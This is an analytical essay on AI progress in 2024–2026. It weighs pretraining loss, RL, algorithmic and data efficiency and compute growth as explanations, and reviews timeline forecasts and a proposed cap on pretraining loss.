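From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, pretraining loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added about 50 points. But AECI rose by 27, from 149 to 176.4, including any gains from OpenAI's use of more RL and longer reasoning.

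One reason may be that GPT-4.5 sets too high a standard. OpenAI had also improved its later training since GPT-4o, so pretraining may have produced only part of those 10 points. Gains from the two stages can also overlap. If RL has already taught a model to solve a kind of problem reliably, a better base model helps less there than it would have before.

If OpenAI releases each new base model after only a little RL, as Nesov believes, the improvement in loss appears immediately, but some of the gain in capability comes in later versions. And if the fall in loss partly reflects a greater emphasis on code, benchmarks would measure less general improvement.

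The mismatch might also mean that RL contributed less in 2026 than in 2024, which would favour the diminishing returns explanation. The OpenAI data cannot rule this out, but they cannot establish it either, because OpenAI has not published how much RL compute its 2026 models used or how well their base models perform before RL.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 include several models with similar losses, which makes them more informative about later training.

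| Anthropic model | Date in 2026 | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 only about two months later, with almost the same pretraining loss. Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher than the internal model from August, again at nearly the same loss. Opus 5.5 also beat that internal model, despite a slightly worse base model. Post-training and inference compute evidently still added several points at a fixed loss. However, these differences are only a little larger than the usual uncertainty of a single score, and Anthropic may have needed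 large increases in RL compute to achieve them.

The three internal models improved by 10.5 points between August and November as their loss fell by 0.013. Pretraining and reinforcement learning may both have contributed, and the figures do not show how much each did. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration available to the public.

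Some abrupt changes in what OpenAI's models can do have also coincided with particular losses. Its models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief. That resembles the thresholds Du found, but RL was improving mathematical reasoning at the same time. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. An index averaged over many benchmarks may also miss such changes, since a few newly solvable problems barely change the average.

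Limited pretraining progress therefore poorly explains any slowdown in 2026, when both companies' losses were falling faster than in the year from mid-2024. Diminishing returns from RL are a more plausible cause in 2026 than they were in 2024, because capability has risen less than the fall in OpenAI's loss would suggest. Testing this directly would require knowing how much RL compute each model used. Similar data is missing for pretraining, so Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether larger runs or better methods reduced the loss.

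## How much progress came from better algorithms and data

Developers improve base models by finding better training methods and better text, as well as by using larger training runs. Both explanations of the slowdown leave out the gains from methods and text, because they are about where compute went and how much it achieved.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train last year, and this year's methods reach the same capability with 10^25. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The developer can keep the saving, or can spend 3 × 10^25 FLOP again and get the model that last year's methods would have produced with 9 × 10^25. Researchers call that last figure effective compute:

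effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

On the illustrative scaling curve with an exponent of 0.1, tripling efficiency at 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss from 2.001 to 1.949. That is about half the improvement a tenfold increase in compute would bring.

The term "algorithmic progress" is a little misleading because it also covers better training data, and Epoch AI prefers "software progress". Summarizing a new method's benefit as a single factor is also a simplification, since some methods help large training runs much more than small ones.

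### Estimates of the yearly gain

To estimate how much progress came from better algorithms and data, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Some pick a level of capability and track how the minimum compute needed to reach it falls over time. Others fit a formula that relates capability to compute and release date.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a formula to models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given pretraining performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall of between 64-fold and 1.5-fold. Growth in compute contributed more to progress in those years than better algorithms did. Ho and colleagues measured capability with their combined benchmark scores and found a faster rate,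 about sixfold a year.

An analysis on the forum LessWrong of models released between 2023 and 2025 gives a much higher figure. For each of a dozen score levels on an average of ten benchmarks, it draws a line through the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gave almost 60-fold. The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some connected just two models released a few weeks apart.

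A commenter objected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make every later model at the same level look remarkably efficient. When the author removed both models and reran the analysis, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the method was unreliable because its results were so scattered. The sample also leaves out closed models with no good compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 would have reached Grok 3's level earlier, plausibly with less compute, and including it would have made the line for that level less steep.

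Even with a better sample, the estimate would measure how fast other developers catch up with a level someone has already reached. Those developers can train on a stronger model's answers, which the leading company can't do, so the 16- to 60-fold range probably overstates how fast better methods improve frontier models.

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same capability |
|---|---|
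| Pretraining performance, 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold |
| Amodei's guess in January 2025 | about 4-fold |
| Many benchmarks combined | about 6-fold |
| Models catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Epoch's review of the literature found estimates of progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Epoch attributes this spread to the shortage of data and to the assumption that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which may have made one published estimate as much as nine times too high. Most estimates also omit much of the improvement in training after pretraining. Epoch's best guess for all training combined is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

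*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that even the lower figures are too high. It excludes the Transformer, the design that all these models use, and the 2022 Chinchilla correction, which showed that developers should train on more text for a given model size. It roughly estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. Amodei's fourfold annual rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years.

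The essay suggests that some gains may be counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. If the company records the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the larger cluster as growth in compute, it counts part of the same improvement twice. The essay's author claims no experience training language models, and the count leaves out data, long contexts and reinforcement learning. The count is therefore compatible with fast overall progress, but it makes a long series of large gains from new architectures hard to believe.

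### Better data and better models

Existing models differ in too many ways to show how much of the gain came from data, so Patel and Han (2026) trained their own in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For the years from 2019 to 2025, they took a public data set and a published recipe from the same year that captured the architecture, optimizer and other methods and settings known at the time. They then trained recipes from some years on data from others, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model.

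The 2019 recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2019 data was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 recipe was OLMo 2's, and the data was UltraFineWeb, which was filtered from scrapes of the whole web using a classifier trained to recognize text that improves a model. Loss on a fixed text would have been an unfair measure for models trained on such different data, so Patel and Han used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

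At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and improvements in recipes over the same period reduced it 3.7-fold. The two effects were nearly independent, and a formula that adds them accounts for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two reductions gives about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, with data contributing 1.5-fold a year and recipes 1.2-fold.

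GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as the largest of these models, and there are good reasons to expect a different balance at that scale. A run of 10^19 FLOP might train a model with 300 million parameters on 5.5 billion tokens, less text than OpenWebText contains. The 12-fold gain therefore probably reflects the quality of the text, and the experiment provides little evidence about the value of more text. Patel and Han add that a small model has little capacity to waste, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering could even harm a large model, which would have to train on the remaining text dozens of times.

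The 3.7-fold figure probably understates what better recipes did for frontier models. Large training runs can become unstable, run out of memory, or leave chips waiting too long for data, in ways that small runs don't. Much of the research on architectures has gone into removing these obstacles, and a test at 10^19 FLOP doesn't measure that benefit.

Another small-scale comparison gives a similar total. Nanochat, a recent model by Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* suggests that this 600-fold fall might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the learning algorithm, 2.5-fold from faster software and 8-fold from data. Excluding hardware, the improvement is 100-fold in seven years, again about 1.9-fold a year. The breakdown is a guess,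 but data is the largest item here too.

Epoch points out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for RL, which also suggests that data matters to them. Companies can also have one model write training text for another. In an early demonstration of distillation, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model BERT with 3% of the compute, a gain of more than 30-fold, but the 3% does not include the compute used to train BERT.

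### Improvements that help only at scale

Many new methods cut the compute needed by a factor that depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study that Epoch discusses, compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Between those points, its advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gives an advantage of more than 20,000-fold.

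That is a very long extrapolation, since none of the LSTM runs reached 10^17 FLOP. But if it is roughly right, much of what researchers measured as progress from new algorithms was the growing benefit of a few old ones. The study attributes most of the gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and made no further algorithmic changes would still have appeared to make algorithmic progress every year, as long as it kept building larger models.

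Stalled compute could therefore also slow measured algorithmic progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a hypothetical example to show how large the effect might be. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. In 2026 it has better methods and either triples its compute or keeps it the same.

| | Compute triples | Compute stays the same |
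|---|---|---|
| Compute of the 2026 model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Compute that 2025 methods would need to match it | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Measured efficiency gain | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Growth in effective compute | 10-fold | 2.5-fold |

The stall lowers the measured efficiency gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, but most of the lost progress comes directly from the missing compute. Davidson thinks this distortion is usually small, because companies probably compare each model with methods only a few months or a year older. The effect could build up over a stall of several years, since new methods would no longer gain value from compute growth.

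Epoch notes that capabilities improved over the year before its review although training compute had grown little, so dependence on scale also can't explain everything. Epoch thinks better data is the more likely reason.

### What Anthropic and Google say

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the company's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said some of these advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that compute is less closely tied to the pace of frontier progress than people expect.

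Even the lowest outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute is above that threshold. Most of Anthropic's models a year later therefore used less compute, even including RL, than OpenAI's largest pretraining run, and the better ones scored well above GPT-4.5.

The word "most" allows for important exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with more than 10^26 FLOP for Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov thinks the models below that threshold are probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If so, the year's strongest Claude models may have come from larger runs. According to 机器之心, the figure also covers only a single training run, so it excludes the experiments that led to the model.

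Anthropic has reasons to present itself as efficient, and McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But McCandlish used the disclosure to argue for regulating models from 10^25 FLOP upward, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic had earlier called a starting point, and expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers. McCandlish also accepted that publishing the figure would help competitors. This makes the figure fairly credible, but the claim about algorithms is harder to check because Anthropic has not published a breakdown.

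"Algorithms" here presumably includes reinforcement learning, so a company that learned to do RL well would report large algorithmic gains even if its pretraining had not changed. Kaplan's statement is therefore compatible with nostalgebraist's explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, that the company began large-scale RL late. It is also compatible with METR's explanation, that AI assistance sped up the company's research.

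Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own progress. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, reports as a main finding that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's research and development as a whole. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

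Google was explaining why one model beat its usual trend, and better algorithms could still have produced much of that trend. Kaplan, by contrast, was describing several years of growth, and he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Google's explanation soon changed. In an interview published in late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Neither company has shown how it divides the credit, so their statements are weaker evidence than the experiments, even though the statements concern much larger models.

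### How far pretraining can improve without larger runs

The estimates allow a rough calculation of what a stall in compute costs. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the compute in OpenAI's largest pretraining run grew about fourfold a year. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the pace without any growth in compute, as a share of the pace with fourfold growth, is

log(efficiency gain) / log(4 × efficiency gain)

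| Yearly efficiency gain | Pace that remains if compute stops growing |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% |
| 3-fold | 44% |
| 6-fold | 56% |
| 10-fold | 62% |

The same percentages give the share of progress that comes from algorithms and data while compute is still growing. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that this share is 60 to 80% for AI progress overall, which would match the bottom of the table or exceed it. But the higher estimates include gains from later training. For base models alone, the controlled experiments and the older pretraining estimate support the first two rows. A developer that stopped enlarging its pretraining runs would then progress at a third to somewhat under half of its former pace, or slightly slower if some methods help only at larger scale.

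Limited compute could therefore have slowed pretraining progress by more than half, but it should not have nearly stopped it. Yet the loss of OpenAI's main models barely changed between GPT-4 and o3. Either OpenAI found few improvements to algorithms and data, or it used them for something other than lowering the loss.

Developers most likely used the efficiency gains to make models cheaper to run. Patel and Han note that developers now train frontier models on up to 100 times as much text as would make the best use of training compute for models of that size. This makes the models smaller than they could be and cheaper to run, both for customers and during RL. Using an efficiency gain this way leaves training compute and loss about the same. OpenAI's test may also have missed some of the improvement, because text chosen to improve reasoning or factual knowledge doesn't necessarily make a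 model better at predicting OpenAI's internal code.

The gains from data may not last. Patel and Han warn that developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, and that pretraining would stall if model-written text is a poor substitute for new human text. They did not test this and have no particular reason to expect it. They also cite a more hopeful suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI could take over the work of improving data sets, since it consists largely of training models on different selections and comparing the results.

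The effect of limited compute also depends on which work it restricts. In 2023 and 2024, most of the growth in OpenAI's computing power went to work other than pretraining its main models, including the experiments that produce better methods. A limit on the size of individual training runs leaves that research intact, but a company-wide chip shortage would slow both the runs and the research. Such a shortage would be a more serious cause of a slowdown than anything OpenAI faced in those years.

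## What each explanation implies for forecasts

The explanations lead to different forecasts for the next one to four years. If limited pretraining compute held models back, progress depends on how soon companies can pay for and power larger data centers. If RL brought a one-time gain, benchmark progress should return to its earlier pace once companies have used up that gain. If most progress comes from better algorithms and data, slower growth in compute matters less, although research on algorithms also needs chips.

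### Larger data centers

If pretraining compute was the limit, base models should improve quickly when much larger training systems open and slowly in between. Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Nesov argued that training compute would follow its recent trend through 2026, when individual companies would get campuses drawing about one gigawatt, and that models trained there would keep appearing through 2027. Staying on trend would then require a five-gigawatt campus by 2028. Nesov saw too little discussion of such campuses to be confident of that date and thought 2029 to 2031 more likely. After that, growth in training compute would probably slow further, because one five-gigawatt campus would cost about $140 billion for computing equipment and another $60 billion for buildings, cooling and power, about eight times the estimated cost of OpenAI's Abilene site.

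By one estimate, pretraining runs in 2028 to 2030 could use about 900 times GPT-4's compute, or 60 times Nesov's figure for GPT-4.5. Growth in compute would then slow unless some AI company earned around a trillion dollars a year. The comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 gave 7 to 13 points of capability per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so a 60-fold increase would add 12 to 23 points. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 in 2024, so the gain would come over four to six years, at 2 to 6 points a year.

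Reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Larger pretraining runs alone therefore can't maintain the recent pace, even if companies build everything in this estimate. Maintaining it would also require further gains from RL or better methods.

### A one-time gain from RL

Nesov argued that METR's time horizons may have grown faster because RL compute was rapidly catching up with pretraining compute, which can happen only once. In his account, Grok 4 had almost completed the catch-up and GPT-5 possibly had too, though newer Nvidia servers that make RL more efficient relative to pretraining could still add a little. After the catch-up, time horizons should grow at their old rate again, from a higher level. Nesov estimated that the whole effect would move the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

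If the time horizon normally doubles every 7 months but doubles every 4 months during the catch-up, a catch-up lasting m months produces m/4 doublings. The old trend would have taken 7 × m/4 = 1.75m months to produce the same number, so models finish 0.75m months ahead of it. A 12-month catch-up puts them 9 months ahead, and the lead stops growing when the catch-up ends.

Nesov combined RL's one-year lead with the expected delay in building data centers. On the old compute trend, five-gigawatt campuses would open in 2028, and models trained on them would appear in 2029. With RL's lead, those models would perform as well as the old time-horizon trend predicted for 2030. If the campuses open one to three years late, models would reach that performance between 2030 and 2032. Nesov estimates that these models would complete month-long tasks between 50% and 80% of the time.

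METR's later measurements allow a rough check. GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023. Doubling every 7 months from there gives 2.2 hours in December 2025 and 2.7 hours in February 2026. For the models from those months, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated about 6.5 and 12 hours, roughly 11 and 15 months ahead of the old trend. The lead is within Nesov's limit for GPT-5.2 and past it for Opus 4.6. Neither result is decisive, because a factor-of-two error in an estimate changes the lead by 7 months.

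The ECI is a better test of whether progress has fallen back to a slower pace, and as of September 2026 it had not. If the catch-up ended in 2025 and nothing replaced it, progress should have dropped towards the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning models. Since it did not, either RL was still producing gains or other improvements took over. The rapid fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from early 2026 makes the second possibility credible. Companies can also improve RL with better tasks and scoring, without giving it a larger share of compute. The one-time-gain argument may still be right about RL compute, but so far it has not predicted overall progress well.

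### A model of slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much a general slowdown in compute would delay progress. Their model starts from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and E is the compute a company uses for experiments. A is a multiplier for algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The function F converts effective compute into a time horizon. λ determines how much research speeds up when experimental compute increases, and β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

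The second equation links algorithms to compute. If A grows too quickly for the available experiments, A^β outgrows E^λ and research slows down. If A grows too slowly, research speeds up. The two terms end up growing at the same rate, so

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means growth in the logarithm, so a change from fourfold to twofold a year halves it. With compute growing as fast as it has, Whitfill and colleagues calculate that A approaches this steady rate within months. They also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. Both then grow at the same rate g, and

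growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The factor γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If γ remains constant, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

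Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year and the time horizon doubles every 7 months. Compute growth then slows to twofold a year, and the time horizon doubles only every 14 months. The table shows how long it would take to get from Claude Opus 4.6 to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80% success, so reaching one month would take 3.8 doublings at 50% success and 7.2 at 80%.

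| Milestone | No slowdown | Compute growth halves immediately | Compute growth halves after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% success | 27 months | 53 months | 29 months |
| One month at 80% success | 50 months | 100 months | 76 months |

A slowdown that begins in two years delays the 50% milestone by less than 3 months, because models have nearly reached it by then. It delays the 80% milestone by 26 months. The slowdown delays distant milestones most because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins.

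Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030. They assumed that the compute a dollar buys would keep improving at its 2018 to 2025 rate and that, after 2030, total compute would keep growing at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. Under these assumptions, growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than the simple trend predicts.

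To check whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since models in the same family share nearly the same training methods. They measured Llama's time horizons directly, though less carefully than METR normally does, and estimated Qwen's from benchmark scores. With a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the variation over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute. This rose to 95% when they corrected for models whose size and training data were out of balance. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and Whitfill and colleagues do not regard the result as decisive. If γ shrinks as compute grows, a slowdown would cause longer delays than they predict.

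The model leaves out researchers and assumes that compute is what limits research on algorithms. It therefore excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more hardware. An appendix adds labor as a second input. If labor and compute matter equally to research, λ equals β, and labor keeps growing at compute's old rate, then halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth to about 63% of its former rate, not 50%. AI agents could supply that labor, and METR's guess that AI assistance caused most of the current acceleration at Anthropic suggests they already do. Whitfill and colleagues think growth in human labor may slow along with compute, in which case halving compute growth would still halve time-horizon growth.

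METR's revised data show the doubling time falling from about 7 months to about 4 for models from 2024 and 2025, a 75% increase in the growth rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' own data, OpenAI's research compute grew at a steady rate over those years. Progress was therefore not strictly proportional to compute growth in the period when developers introduced large-scale RL. Something changed how much capability a given amount of compute produced, and a model based only on compute growth cannot predict when that will happen again or when it will stop.

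### If algorithms matter most

Earlier studies of algorithmic efficiency suggest a smaller effect from a slowdown, if algorithms keep improving at their old rate. The table compares that assumption with Whitfill and colleagues' model. It uses Nesov's estimate that the largest training systems grow 3.55-fold a year, of which 1.4-fold comes from cheaper computation and the rest from higher spending. Each percentage is the share of the old pace that remains.

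| How algorithms improve | Compute growth halves (to 1.9-fold a year) | Spending stops growing (1.4-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute growth | 50% | 27% |
| 3-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 73% | 61% |
| 10-fold a year, whatever happens to compute | 82% | 74% |

If companies stopped increasing their spending, progress could therefore fall to about a quarter of its old pace, or only to about three-quarters. The outcome depends mostly on whether researchers can keep finding better methods without more chips for experiments. The lower two rows are probably too optimistic, because experiments need chips and some methods help only in larger training runs. The top row is probably too pessimistic if AI systems are taking over part of the research.

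Recent evidence gives some support to the weaker effect. thezvi quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee, as saying that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. But companies made those efficiency gains while their total compute was still growing several-fold a year, so the gains don't show how fast algorithms would improve during a compute shortage.

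### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year. Much more RL and successful large pretraining runs might have brought time horizons of 8 hours by August. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that the extra compute had not produced very large jumps. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He noted that the data would also fit a single jump with o3 followed by a return to nearly the old rate.

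Greenblatt therefore expected time horizons to double about every 170 days over the next two years, reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He thought diminishing returns from RL on a fixed base model could slow progress further, because developers had not scaled up RL for long enough to show that its returns would continue.

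Progress then ran ahead of this forecast. A forecast of 80 hours at the start of 2028, with doublings every 170 days, implies a time horizon of about 3.7 hours in December 2025 and 4.7 hours in February 2026. METR estimated 6.5 hours for December, 5 months ahead of the forecast, and 12 hours for February, nearly 8 months ahead. METR had changed its task set in the meantime, and both estimates have wide error ranges, but both are above the forecast. Greenblatt had seen no particular reason to expect qualitatively faster progress over those two years.

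He was right that GPT-5 probably did not have a much better base model, but he took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected lower returns from pretraining than from RL. A large fall in loss began within a year, which shows that a lab's choice not to build a much better base model is weak evidence about what pretraining can still do.

Ord expected slower gains too. In October 2025, he argued that pretraining had stalled and that RL could not be scaled up cheaply for much longer, so companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He thought this lengthened AI timelines.

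OpenAI's loss data support his premise for 2025, at least for the company's main products. The slowdown he expected did not happen in the next year, and pretraining recovered. His narrower claim, that further gains from RL would require enormous increases in compute, remains unresolved because no company has published the figures needed to check it.

### The AI Futures Project's changing timelines

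The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated.

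In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to delay these events further.

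Their forecast dates then moved earlier. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading AI company would keep using to write software even if the alternative to giving it up were laying off all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo changed his date partly because METR's trend was faster, and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to lower his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one year.

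That change shows a weakness in forecasting from time horizons. Reducing the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast more than 6 months earlier at a 4-month doubling time, even though the trend is the same. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. It adds forecasts based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

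The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), all the forecasters expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029.

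The forecasters read METR's report as evidence that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's numbers give about the same result. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in the group's most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4%.

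Even without further acceleration, extending the recent pace in a straight line puts a superhuman AI researcher at July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. But several of the calculations rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's internal data, so they could share the same errors. Reasonable alternative analyses of METR's data gave speed-ups as low as 1.1 times. The group also could not settle on why its own model had been wrong, which is a good reason to give the new dates wide margins.

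Slower compute growth plays little part in the AI Futures Project's new forecast. Nesov and Whitfill and colleagues expect most of that slowdown around 2028 or later, so they and the AI Futures Project could both be right if AI automates research before then. If it does not, limits on spending and power would become important just as the forecast failed.

### Whether RL still needs better base models

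The forecast for 2027 also depends on whether RL can keep improving models without better pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says it is plausible that current base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher fairly efficiently, but that it is unclear how much further progress requires better base models.

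OpenAI's 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 supports forecasts that RL can keep improving existing base models, because pretraining loss barely changed between the two. Base models in late 2026 are also considerably better than GPT-4o's. But the controlled experiments on chess and arithmetic found that RL achieves more with a better base model, and some of the strongest gains of 2026 came while pretraining loss was falling. Existing base models may allow several more rounds of improvement but still not be good enough to produce AI that can replace a whole research team.

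Pachocki expects base models to keep improving anyway. In his post, he raises the possibility of an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as soon as 2027. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki expects AI-driven research to trigger it. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows when OpenAI's released models would reach that range, starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 in November 2026.

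| Assumed yearly fall in loss | Basis | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 | pace since February 2026 | April 2027 | May 2027 |
| 0.04 | average since GPT-4 | May 2028 | November 2028 |
| 0.022 | pace from 2022 through 2025 | August 2029 | July 2030 |

If OpenAI's recent acceleration came mostly from releasing several years of accumulated improvements at once, the middle row is a better guide than the first. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached a loss of 0.732, which favours an earlier date. However, Pachocki, who has seen far more of this research than outsiders have, says only that the 2027 advances "could conceivably" happen. The link between a loss of 0.70 and transformative abilities is also uncertain, because nobody correctly predicted which abilities would appear at earlier losses.

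How much a cap on pretraining loss would slow AI progress depends on the same question, because RL could continue under the cap. Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. If RL needs better base models, such a cap would eventually slow the whole system's progress. If existing base models are enough, companies could still build a superhuman AI researcher. Larsen and colleagues think it could then probably design more capable systems despite the cap. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's concerns that companies would have a reason to push RL harder, despite its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods.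 Those methods, unused under the cap, would let companies catch up quickly if it ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour a cap, preferably alongside limits on algorithmic research and on progress outside pretraining.
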